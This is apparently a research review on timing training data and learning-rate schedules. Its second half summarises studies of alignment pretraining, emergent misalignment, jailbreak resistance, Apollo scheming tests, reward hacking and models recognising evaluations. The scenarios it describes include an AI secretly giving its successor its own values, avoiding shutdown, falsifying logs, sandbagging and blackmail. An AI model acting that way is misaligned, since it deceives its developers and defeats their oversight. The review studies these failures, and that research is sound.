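### Replay with a very small curated set

The full-decay runs agree with Kotha and Liang (2026), who found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replaying general web text in the final stage can improve performance on the target domain as well as protect what the model already knew, which at first seems odd. They trained 150-million-parameter models on four billion tokens, with only four million distinct tokens from the target domain. The target domains were mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) and instructions (FLAN).

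Each gain is expressed as a data-efficiency factor. A factor of two means the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Best midtraining schedule, with some target data allowed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| FLAN | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The baseline uses the same kind of training, but without replay and with all target data at the end. The paper attributes the values 1.87 and 2.06 to FineMath in a figure caption but to FLAN in its results sections. Replay helped most when the earlier stage contained no target data, and it no longer helped when three-quarters of the target data had already appeared in that stage.

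Changing the learning-rate schedule had a much larger effect. In midtraining, lowering the rate only over the last 10% of the run, instead of over all of it, made FineMath 28.47 times as data-efficient. The target data, repeated 32 times, filled about the last 3% of the run. If the decay was linear to zero, the average learning rate on that data would have been less than 2% of the peak under the long decay and about 16% under the short one.

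Some of the midtraining gain from replay may have the same cause. Replay lengthens the final stage, so the target data start earlier, at a higher learning rate. With 75% replay, the final stage would take up about an eighth of the run and begin before the decay. This cannot explain the gain from replay in fine-tuning, because the final stage there had its own learning-rate cycle and replay did not move the target data to a higher part of that cycle.

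The fine-tuning result therefore conflicts with the matched-decay runs, in which pure mathematics did best. Repetition is a plausible reason for the difference. Kotha and Liang suspect that models overfit to a small target set and that replay reduces this overfitting. The models in the matched-decay runs never saw the same mathematics twice. Kotha and Liang also suggest that replay reduces a brief jump in the loss at the start of fine-tuning.

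The rule about when to start the decay may also not always hold when data are repeated. Kotha and Liang got the best results with a decay over the last 5 to 10% of training, which starts before the target data when those data fill only the last 3%. A very small set that the model sees many times may need a lower learning rate than a large set that it sees once.

In two larger tests on Llama 3.1 8B models, replay raised accuracy on web-navigation tasks by up to 4.5% and on Basque questions by up to 2%. Replay added training steps in these tests, so the runs with replay used more computation than the runs without it.

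### Larger updates when curated data arrive

Li and colleagues found that extra curated data helped with WSD but slightly hurt with cosine decay, which fits the same pattern. If they used the schedules from their preceding test, the learning rate under cosine decay had already fallen to about 12% of its peak when the extra data arrived, while the rate under WSD was still at its peak.

Changing the batch size is another way to get more from curated data, because smaller batches give more updates for the same number of tokens. Zhu and colleagues extend their noise model to choose the batch size and the data order together, and find that the best choice depends on the main obstacle to training. If it is noise, the batch size should drop when cleaner data arrive, since lower noise allows smaller batches and therefore more updates. If it is slow learning, the batch should stay small for most of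 the run and grow only near the end, with the clean data last.

Their practical schedule, Drop-Stable-Rampup, cuts the batch size when the curated data arrive, keeps it low for a while and then raises it. They tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, using 108 billion tokens of midtraining data. It averaged 51.46 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 49.76 for WSD and 48.48 for cosine decay. In a second test on public mathematics and code, every schedule used the same checkpoint and data order. Drop-Stable-Rampup scored 28.69 on the 15-billion-parameter model, where the best alternative scored 23.44, and 18.49 on a 600-million-parameter model, where the best alternative scored 15.22. It took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long to run.

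The benefit of smaller batches depended on the data. On the curated data, cutting the batch to a quarter of its size and then raising it scored 49.07, against 47.71 for raising it from the start. On ordinary pretraining data, the cut did slightly worse, scoring 33.24 against 33.79. A constant small batch took more steps than either schedule but scored only 46.94 on the curated data, so taking more steps was not enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues always put the curated data last, so they tested how to train on late data but not whether late placement is best.

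Developers could also choose data to suit the learning-rate decay. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that selects training samples by their gradients. The loss rises steeply when the weights move in some directions and gently in others. The method favours samples that add little noise in the steep directions while making progress in the gentle ones, and it achieved state-of-the-art results at several model sizes. On this account, a general quality score is not enough to choose data for the annealing phase.

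### Whether a falling rate makes late data count for more

If a falling learning rate makes late data more influential, placing data late should help more under decay than at a constant rate. The published losses of the 630-million-parameter model allow a direct check. Both placements below use the same ten billion tokens of mathematics. One makes mathematics 60% of the mix over the last 7,958 of 10,000 steps, and the other trains on mathematics alone over the last 4,775.

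| Learning rate | 60% mix, earlier | Pure mathematics, later | Advantage of later placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.4672 | 1.4217 | 0.0455 |
| Decay over the last 40% of the window | 1.4039 | 1.3690 | 0.0349 |
| Decay over the whole window | 1.4133 | 1.3826 | 0.0307 |

Later placement had its largest advantage at the constant learning rate. The schedules within a row differ slightly because the decay follows the data window and is therefore longer for the earlier mix. But the full-decay runs and those of Luo and colleagues use the same schedule for every data order, and their results also contradict the claim.

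The decay still lowered the loss for both placements, and the best result in the table combines mathematics data placed late with a short decay. So when a developer adds curated data while lowering the learning rate, both changes can contribute to the improvement, even though each reduces the other's benefit. This agrees with the influence formula, in which a lower learning rate shrinks an example's effect, but more of that effect survives when less training follows.

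A checkpoint from before the learning-rate decay may be more useful than the finished one to outsiders who want to add data to a released model. Kotha and Liang found that midtraining within a single learning-rate schedule was 2.77 to 9.92 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning after a completed decay. They ask developers to release the weights and optimizer state from before the decay.

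## Alignment documents added early, late or throughout: two controlled pretraining studies

In the preceding experiments, the data added late in training taught models mathematics, code or the format of a test. Alignment documents describe how AI systems do or should behave, and developers add them to change what a model tends to choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Geodesic Research, an AI safety group in Cambridge, tested whether adding these documents works and how much their timing matters.

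Ordinary web text contains many stories and papers about AIs that deceive people or seize power. Tice and colleagues worried that a model told to act as an AI assistant might predict that an AI behaves this way, and then do so itself. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the developers' intentions. If this happens, documents about well-behaved AIs might have the opposite effect.

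### The documents and the two-choice test

The test has 4,174 questions, which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation an AI is in and offers it two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it its own values while making it look compliant. The misaligned action always has some appeal for the AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Tice and colleagues asked every question in four layouts, with the options in both orders, and measured how often the tested model picked the misaligned action. Random guessing would pick it 50% of the time.

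About two-thirds of the questions (2,671) come from blog posts, essays and podcasts. For each of these, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 questions come from a textbook on AI safety and have no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the training data.

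All models have 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the test format. Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents in one of three ways:

- Throughout: about 1% of the tokens in both stages, or 5.5 billion tokens in total.
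- Midtraining only: 500 million tokens, again about 1% of the mix.
- Continued pretraining: 500 million tokens after midtraining, mixed with 500 million tokens of replay.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices by the base models, before any post-training.

| Synthetic documents | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| None, and most ordinary text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 |
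| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Aligned AIs, continued pretraining | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 |
| Misaligned AIs, continued pretraining | 73.5 | 67.9 |

The best-known result is the fall from 45% to 9% when documents about aligned AIs are added throughout training and the rest of the data is left unfiltered. Removing existing text about AI helped much less, even though the filter discarded 9.3% of the pretraining data.

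In base models, documents added later changed the rate of misaligned actions more, whether they raised or lowered it. Adding a tenth of the documents in midtraining had a larger effect than spreading the full set over the whole run, and continued pretraining had a larger effect still. The two continued-pretraining models started from the same checkpoint and had the same learning-rate schedule, amount of replay and number of synthetic tokens, yet one chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time and the other 73.5%. That difference must come from the content of the documents rather than the schedule.

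### What remained after post-training

People use post-trained models rather than base models, so Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety according to the main text. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows misaligned choices after both steps. The middle column gives results with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model that it is a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

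| Synthetic documents | Matching questions, no system prompt | Matching questions, with system prompt | Held-out questions, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 33.5 | 29.2 |
| Aligned, throughout | 13.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 24.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| Aligned, continued pretraining | 15.2 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 26.9 | 20.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 44.6 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
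| Misaligned, continued pretraining | 45.7 | 42.6 | 39.0 |

Without a system prompt, adding the documents throughout training now did best, at 13.2%, followed by continued pretraining at 15.2%. The standard errors across the eight question formats are 1.5 and 0.7 points, so these two results are hard to tell apart. The gap is slightly larger on the held-out questions, and it disappears on the matching questions when the system prompt is used.

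Post-training made all three aligned models worse. The continued-pretraining model rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, and the midtraining model from 6.0% to 24.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter. Their documents are about deception and power-seeking, while the safety conversations in post-training are mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests.

After post-training, the model given synthetic documents in continued pretraining kept 45% of its original advantage over the model without them. The model given them in midtraining kept 28%, and the one given them throughout kept 61%. Adding documents early may therefore make the effect last longer, even though it does not improve the base model's score. The clearest comparison is between the midtraining model and the one with documents throughout, because both saw 500 million tokens of them in midtraining. The five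 billion tokens added earlier made the base model's rate slightly worse (9.2% against 6.0%) but the post-trained model's rate 11 points better.

The late misalignment documents also had a lasting effect. After the same post-training, both late variants had misalignment rates about ten points above the baseline. The model trained with misalignment documents throughout, however, finished by choosing the misaligned action less often than the baseline did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They cannot explain why the same model's misalignment rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed.

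Some released models do about as well without any of these documents. Ai2's OLMo 3 7B scored 15.2% without a system prompt, the same as the continued-pretraining model, and OLMo 2 7B scored 7.7% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, better than every model in the table. These models are more capable and had different post-training, so the comparison is not controlled, but it does show that a model can score low on this test without alignment documents.

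### Change per token and cost

The table roughly estimates influence per token as the fall in the misalignment rate, in percentage points, per billion tokens of alignment documents. The figures are for the matching questions, with no system prompt after post-training.

| Placement | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Midtraining only | 77 | 21 |
| Continued pretraining | 88 | 39 |

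After post-training, a token in continued pretraining counted about ten times as much as a token spread over the whole run. This ratio is weaker evidence about timing than it seems, because the runs with late documents also used one-eleventh as many of them. A misalignment rate can't fall below zero, so the first few hundred million tokens are bound to lower it more than the next five billion. During midtraining, the models were usually close to their final rates early on, which suggests that even 500 million tokens was more than they needed. Isolating the effect of timing would require a model trained with 500 million tokens of the documents at the start of the run or spread throughout it, and Tice and colleagues trained no such model.

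Continued pretraining costs a developer far less than a full run. A full run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for 550 billion tokens, or roughly 36 hours per billion. At the $1.75 per hour that Tice and colleagues assume, the full run costs $35,000, while a billion tokens of continued pretraining costs about $64. Generating the documents costs more than training on them. Text from commercial models costs about $500 per billion tokens, so the 500 million tokens would cost about $250.

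The whole intervention thus costs a little over $300, less than 1% of the price of the model. The developer then has to repeat the post-training, and by the same measure, the four billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning would take about 145 hours, or another $250. Adding documents throughout an already planned run would also be affordable, at perhaps $3,000 for 5.5 billion tokens of text and the extra training, but a developer who wants to change those documents has to pretrain again.

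### Other differences between the runs

None of the late variants is annealing in the strict sense. Pretraining ended at a learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Tice and colleagues then raised it to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, three-quarters of the original peak, and lowered it to zero over midtraining. They did the same for continued pretraining. They therefore added the late documents at a fairly high learning rate, and the experiment does not show what effect the documents would have in the last steps of an ordinary decay.

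The documents were spread evenly over a cosine decay in both midtraining and continued pretraining, so their average learning rate was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ in each. The learning rate therefore can't explain why continued pretraining had more effect. The remaining explanations are recency and the documents' share of the mix, which changed together. The documents were 1% of the midtraining mix but half of the continued pretraining mix, and in midtraining much of the other data came after them.

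A longer continued-pretraining run, with enough replayed ordinary data that the documents made up 1% of it, would help to separate the two. Tice and colleagues also don't report a continued-pretraining run on replayed data alone. This hardly matters for the base models, because the aligned and misaligned versions ended up so far apart.

Each model comes from one training run, and the reported standard errors cover only the wording and order of the questions, not variation between random seeds. According to a summary of the December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on filtered data with 500 million tokens of alignment documents in midtraining scored 35% after post-training without a system prompt. The revised paper reports 20.4% for a model with the same description. Changes to the documents or to post-training may explain the difference, but either way, a two-point gap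 between placements is weak evidence that placement matters.

Another concern is that the documents resemble the test, since language models wrote them from the test questions, with both options in the prompt. The held-out questions only partly address this, because the same model wrote them in the same format about the same kinds of risk. One commenter on the draft suspected that much of the effect came from this resemblance, pointing out that more general stories about good AIs had worked poorly.

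In that comparison, Tice and colleagues replaced the documents in midtraining with public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion (881 million tokens), or with stories about a virtuous being named by a special token (346 million). Both did much worse than the targeted documents. Tice and colleagues point out that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Their explanation and the commenter's both fit the results. Results from a personality questionnaire also suggest that the effect is narrow. The aligned base model scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but its scores on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure hardly changed, and post-training removed most of the differences.

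The test measures something beyond the wording of the documents. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant, and 99% of the time when Tice and colleagues asked it what a misaligned AI would choose. But choosing the right answer in a short scenario is very different from acting well over a long task with tools, which models of the size studied can't do.

The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when alignment documents were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Adding them throughout lowered scores by 11 points each on ARC-Easy and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, while adding them late lowered the MMLU score by six points. But continued pretraining on misalignment documents, with the same number of tokens and the same schedule, left the average at 49%. Some of the loss may therefore be due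 to chance or specific to the aligned texts, rather than a general effect of adding synthetic documents late.

### Further training on harmless and harmful data

Developers and customers often fine-tune a finished model to teach it a new skill, and earlier research found that this can weaken safety training even when the new data are harmless. To test this, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Every model's misalignment rate stayed roughly the same as it was after post-training, whatever its pretraining data.

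The December draft reported that after about 120 million tokens of similar data, the model without synthetic documents and the one with misalignment documents returned to the rates they had before post-training, while the aligned model improved. The draft presented this as evidence that models revert to what they learned in pretraining. The revised paper used about six times as much data and reported no such return. Its results therefore support the claim that the effect survives mild further training, but no longer support the claim that alignment documents protect a model whose post-training wears off.

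The alignment documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model learns from harmful examples in one small area. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. All four, including the one with alignment documents throughout pretraining, began to give extreme answers to unrelated questions, and none of the pretraining datasets gave consistently better results. After the training on financial advice, the model with alignment documents was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it recommended absolute censorship.

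Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, on which leading developers now spend much of their effort. Geodesic Research has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through production post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same approach on a model similar to o4-mini.

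### Safety data from the start or from the middle

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, focused on harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions, more than on how an AI behaves when its own interests are at stake. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they began adding safety data.

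To make the safety data, a language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and it turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In some runs, harmful text also carried a warning tag, inserted at random positions. One model trained on the safety data from the start of the run, a second after 20% of the tokens and a third after 60%, and all three continued with it to the end. Until then, the second and third models trained only on text that a filter had judged safe, and a fourth model trained on such text throughout.

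Sam and colleagues generated answers with ordinary top-k sampling and with SafeBeam. Top-k sampling picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely tokens. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers in parallel and repeatedly discards the half in which the warning tag is most likely to come next. It therefore depends on how well the model has learned to connect the tag with harmful text.

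The best starting point depended on the method:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completes harmful prompts | 20% or 60% | Start |
| Assistant answers harmful requests | Middle of the run | Start |
| The same, after fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | Start |
| Optimised attack strings added to the request | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. A model trained without harmful material apparently does not learn to avoid it, which is consistent with the modest benefit Tice and colleagues got from filtering.

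Sam and colleagues tentatively suggest that a middle start works well because a model needs to learn language and general facts before safety data can teach it more than shallow cues. Lessons built on that knowledge may also be harder to remove. In their account, SafeBeam benefits from an early start because more training strengthens the link between the tag and harmful content. Tests of the models' internal activations support this second explanation, since a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the tagged data had been there from the beginning.

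Forgetting may also explain part of the result. If a finished model keeps almost nothing specific from its earliest batches, as Bergsma, Dey and Hestness found, leaving safety data out of the first fifth of training should do little harm. This would explain why starting at 20% is no worse than starting at the beginning, though not why it is sometimes better.

Before fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 60% was among the best choices under ordinary sampling. Afterwards, starting at about 20% gave the best results, and Sam and colleagues also describe a start at 0% as beneficial. A late start seems to have produced safety that was greater at first but less durable. Similarly, documents that Tice and colleagues added only in midtraining lost most of their advantage in post-training.

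However, the amount of safety data changed along with its timing. Safety data was in the mix for 600 billion tokens when it was included from the start, but for only 240 billion when it was introduced 60% of the way through training. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results because more data did not consistently make the models safer. That is a fair reply, but it does not rule out the possibility that more data helps while an early start hurts. They also average over repeated sampling of answers, which does not show how much a second pretraining run would differ.

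Their study neither confirms nor refutes the findings of Tice and colleagues about late documents. The run that introduced safety data latest still had 240 billion tokens of training left, nearly five times the length of Tice and colleagues' whole midtraining stage, and no run confined the safety data to the end. Every model given safety data kept receiving it until the last step, so the experiment varies how early the data start but not how recently the model saw them. The two studies also measure different behaviors, refusing to help with a crime and choosing to accept shutdown, which may reflect separate dispositions. Both studies do suggest that a developer can leave such data out of the first part of pretraining without losing much.

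### The same reflections at the start or in the cooldown

Both experiments lack a comparison with equal amounts of data early and late. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to one. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging their content by a written set of values called a constitution. The comments average 53 tokens each and total about 2.7 billion tokens. One model trained on them throughout training, and another only in the annealing phase, or cooldown. That phase repeated the documents along with their comments but computed the loss only on the comments, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens.

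After identical fine-tuning, the early version did clearly better on tests of values. With three billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, it chose the risky action in unfamiliar moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the cooldown version, which did no better than a model without comments. It also scored 14 points higher than the cooldown version on the harder questions about the constitution. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, these gaps were only about 4 and 7 points. But the cooldown version was as good as the early one, or slightly better, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

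Further training on chemistry lessons weakened alignment in every model, but the models given comments early still did better on values. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply regardless of when the comments were added. On one set of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry examples brought it back to about 2%.

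The early advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the fine-tuning answers expressed the same values in the same manner as the comments. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning has to connect the assistant to a character the model already learned in pretraining. In one test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never cited them.

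This seems to conflict with the finding by Tice and colleagues that late documents worked nearly as well as documents added throughout training. The difference could arise because the documents in that study describe AIs in situations very like the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues used comments on ordinary web pages and tested the model on new dilemmas. Late data may be enough to teach a model how an AI acts in familiar scenarios, but a broader change in values may take longer exposure.

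The learning rate is another possible explanation. Tice and colleagues raised it again before adding their late documents, whereas the cooldown comments were added while it was falling. The fixed-budget mathematics runs under full decay showed how much a low rate can hide the benefit of late placement. Training on the cooldown comments at a constant rate, or after a new warmup, would show whether they came too late in training or only at too low a learning rate.

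## OpenAI's test: does the effect survive reasoning training?

Tice and colleagues ended their post-training with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but leading developers then do long runs of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested whether the effect of the same documents survives that stage, using a base model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The documents still shifted the finished models' answers to closely related multiple-choice questions. But alignment documents did not consistently improve the models' behavior in conversations or in tasks where they used tools.

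### One base model, three versions

OpenAI made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. It trained one on 230,000 of the alignment documents that Tice and colleagues had released (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misalignment documents. The third, the baseline, skipped this step. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with rewards for verifiably correct answers.

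OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. The three finished models did about equally well on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on competitive programming problems, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in their behaviour.

The documents had the advantage of coming directly before post-training and making up the whole mix, a larger share than in any run of the original study. OpenAI does not state the learning rate for this step, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a falling rate.

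### Results by distance from the documents

OpenAI tested the models on the original two-choice questions, seven chat tests, and agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task and has a chance to cheat or deceive.

| Tests | Alignment documents compared with misalignment documents | Document models compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with matching documents | Clearly better | Alignment model above it, misalignment model below |
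| Held-out textbook questions | Better, by a smaller margin | Same order |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, better on one, worse on one | Both as good or better on all seven |
| Agentic tests | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

On the two-choice questions, all three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' smaller models had, and the gaps between the three were smaller. The smaller gaps may partly reflect a ceiling effect, since the documents can do little to improve a model that nearly always picks the aligned action.

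One chat test measures compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and another checks for deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT. Other tests include questions about the model's goals and scenarios that give it a reason to blackmail someone or remove a safety check. The alignment model did better than the misalignment model on blackmail but worse on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark, a set of hard decisions about human well-being in fields such as health and law.

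The agentic tests included coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and scenarios from the evaluation group Apollo Research that check whether a model secretly breaks rules or underperforms on purpose. The alignment model scored better than the other versions on two Apollo scenarios, about colluding with another AI agent and falsifying a log, and worse than the others on one about checking a long document. With this many tests and only one training run per version, chance is likely to produce some differences in both directions.

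### Scores during reinforcement learning

The three models' scores on the two-choice questions did not converge during reinforcement learning, which suggests that it did not steadily erase what the documents had taught. The scores of the alignment model and the baseline stayed level or fell slightly, while the misalignment model's score rose for a time and then fell. OpenAI says the effects of the misalignment documents tend to disappear after reasoning training, but a clear difference remained on these questions.

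Scores improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail, although none of the rewards concerned alignment. OpenAI concludes that further reinforcement learning affected behaviour on the more distant tests more than the documents did. The alignment model's lead over the baseline was clearest in the early steps, so the documents may partly have sped up a change that would have happened without them.

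The narrow effect of the documents therefore survived, but there was no broad effect. Reinforcement learning may have removed a broad effect, or the documents may never have had one. To find out, OpenAI could give each version a short round of supervised fine-tuning, enough for it to hold a conversation and use tools, and run the chat and agentic tests before any reinforcement learning.

### Why misalignment documents might help

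The most surprising result is that training on stories of AIs deceiving their developers never lowered a chat score below the baseline. Both document models did substantially better than the baseline on blackmail and on the Alignment Generalization Benchmark. OpenAI says it has no good explanation, but guesses that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more prominent in what the model has learned, so that it picks up good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. The two sets are similar in that every document describes an AI facing a choice and explains why it acted as it did.

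Tice and colleagues saw a similar benefit from misalignment documents spread throughout training, but the ones they added late in training, which are closer to OpenAI's, made the finished models worse than the baseline. OpenAI's misalignment model also did worse than the baseline on the same questions. Salience can therefore explain at most the results on tests distant from the documents. On tests close to the documents, the results depended on whether the AI in the documents behaved well.

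To support the guess, OpenAI cites *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), in which Li, Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with many toxic posts. The forum text made the base models more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to detect in their internal activations. When the researchers steered those activations away from toxicity, models trained with some forum text became less toxic than the model trained on clean text alone.

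The parallel is incomplete because Li and colleagues followed pretraining with a step aimed directly at reducing toxicity. OpenAI's reinforcement learning had no such target, so it is unclear what good behaviour the model could have learned more quickly.

Another OpenAI experiment gives some reason to doubt that exposure to the topic is enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with difficult conversations that called for traits such as honesty and caution. When they rewarded those traits, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When they used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. However,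 reinforcement learning on such conversations is different from training on documents that explain an AI's choices.

OpenAI's design also cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that the improvement may have come from training on more tokens, whatever their topic. The baseline skipped the document stage, so it trained on 340 million fewer tokens than the other two versions. A fourth version, trained on as many synthetic documents about something other than AI, would show whether the topic contributed to the improvement.

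### What the null result rules out

The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, added just before post-training, will not by themselves make a reasoning model behave much better in general. The tests were probably sensitive enough to detect a large improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues used many of the same tests, including Model Spec compliance, Apollo's scenarios and the impossible coding tasks, and their 5% of rewarded conversations raised the scores. However, they worked with different models, and a single run per version could easily hide a small effect of the documents.

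OpenAI concedes that the models may have recognised the tests. If all three behaved well because they recognised them, the results would not show real differences between the models. Recognition becomes more common during this kind of training. In a separate study of o3, OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning identified an alignment test as a test in 2% of cases early in reinforcement learning and in 20.6% later, before any safety training.

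The deception test is less open to this objection because it uses real ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged only about 5% of replayed ChatGPT conversations to be tests, but almost all traditional test material. The conversations in the deception test are less typical, since OpenAI selected them because they provoked deception. Still, the alignment and misalignment models scored about the same on the deception test, so test recognition is probably not the only reason the two look alike.

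OpenAI also concedes three limits of the documents themselves:

- It tried only one type of document, fictional scenarios, and suggests demonstrations of good behaviour or texts about a model's own rules as alternatives.
- The dose of 340 million tokens may have been too small. A similar dose was enough to change answers to the two-choice questions in the original study, but a broader change may take more.
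- It added the documents at only one point, and earlier placement might last better through reinforcement learning.

Of these concessions, the one about placement matters most for timing. Tice et al. and Minder et al. both found signs that early data have a broader or more lasting effect. OpenAI may therefore have tested the placement that took the least compute to try but was least likely to produce a broad and lasting effect.

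OpenAI mentions the lack of replay only when it describes the setup. The original continued-pretraining run used replay, which Kotha and Liang found can also help a model learn the new material. The equal scores on science and programming suggest that omitting replay did no lasting damage to ability, but they do not show whether the documents would have had a broader effect with it.

Later experiments suggest that the type of document matters. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents and an equal amount of replay data. The documents said that AIs may behave unsafely only in a special context marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with that token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. On tests unrelated to the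 advice, the model gave misaligned responses 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same prompts but wasn't trained on the documents. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the OpenAI experiment, also took part in this work.

The documents also reduced misalignment when the later training was reinforcement learning. But the method did not work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. It also did no better than inoculation prompting, which simply means telling the model during fine-tuning that bad behaviour is wanted there.

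Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a worse result when they trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B on 200 million tokens of documents and an equal amount of ordinary text. The documents presented reward hacking (earning a reward by exploiting flaws in a task) as compatible with good behaviour. The trained model described reward hacking favourably and kept this view when challenged. Reinforcement learning then taught it to hack coding tests, and it became more misaligned than a model that had learned the same hacks without the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

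Other documents in the same study, which linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, did have the intended effect after reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association but have trouble overriding one the model already has. The model's stated views also did not predict its behavior after further training, so tests that stay close to the documents may be a poor guide to that behavior.

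The absence of safety training also limits OpenAI's result. Documents may work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI's pipeline contained none. The early comments of Minder and colleagues helped on moral dilemmas only after matching fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also reports that some benefits of its documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Giving OpenAI's three versions the same safety training would show whether the documents make that training more effective.

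## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: documents about a model's own values before fine-tuning

Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have trained models on documents that describe the character the developers want the model itself to have, often with the reasons for it. The chat training that follows usually demonstrates the same values. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its model on stories about invented AIs, and nothing in the later training showed the model how to behave. Two projects at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind found improvements in situations unlike the training data, though only one of the three tested its models after reinforcement learning.

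### From a written character to a training set

The method begins with a text that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. A language model expands the text into thousands of documents written like ordinary web pages, and a base model trains on them before supervised fine-tuning on conversations. Two of the three projects call training on these documents midtraining, though strictly it is continued pretraining.

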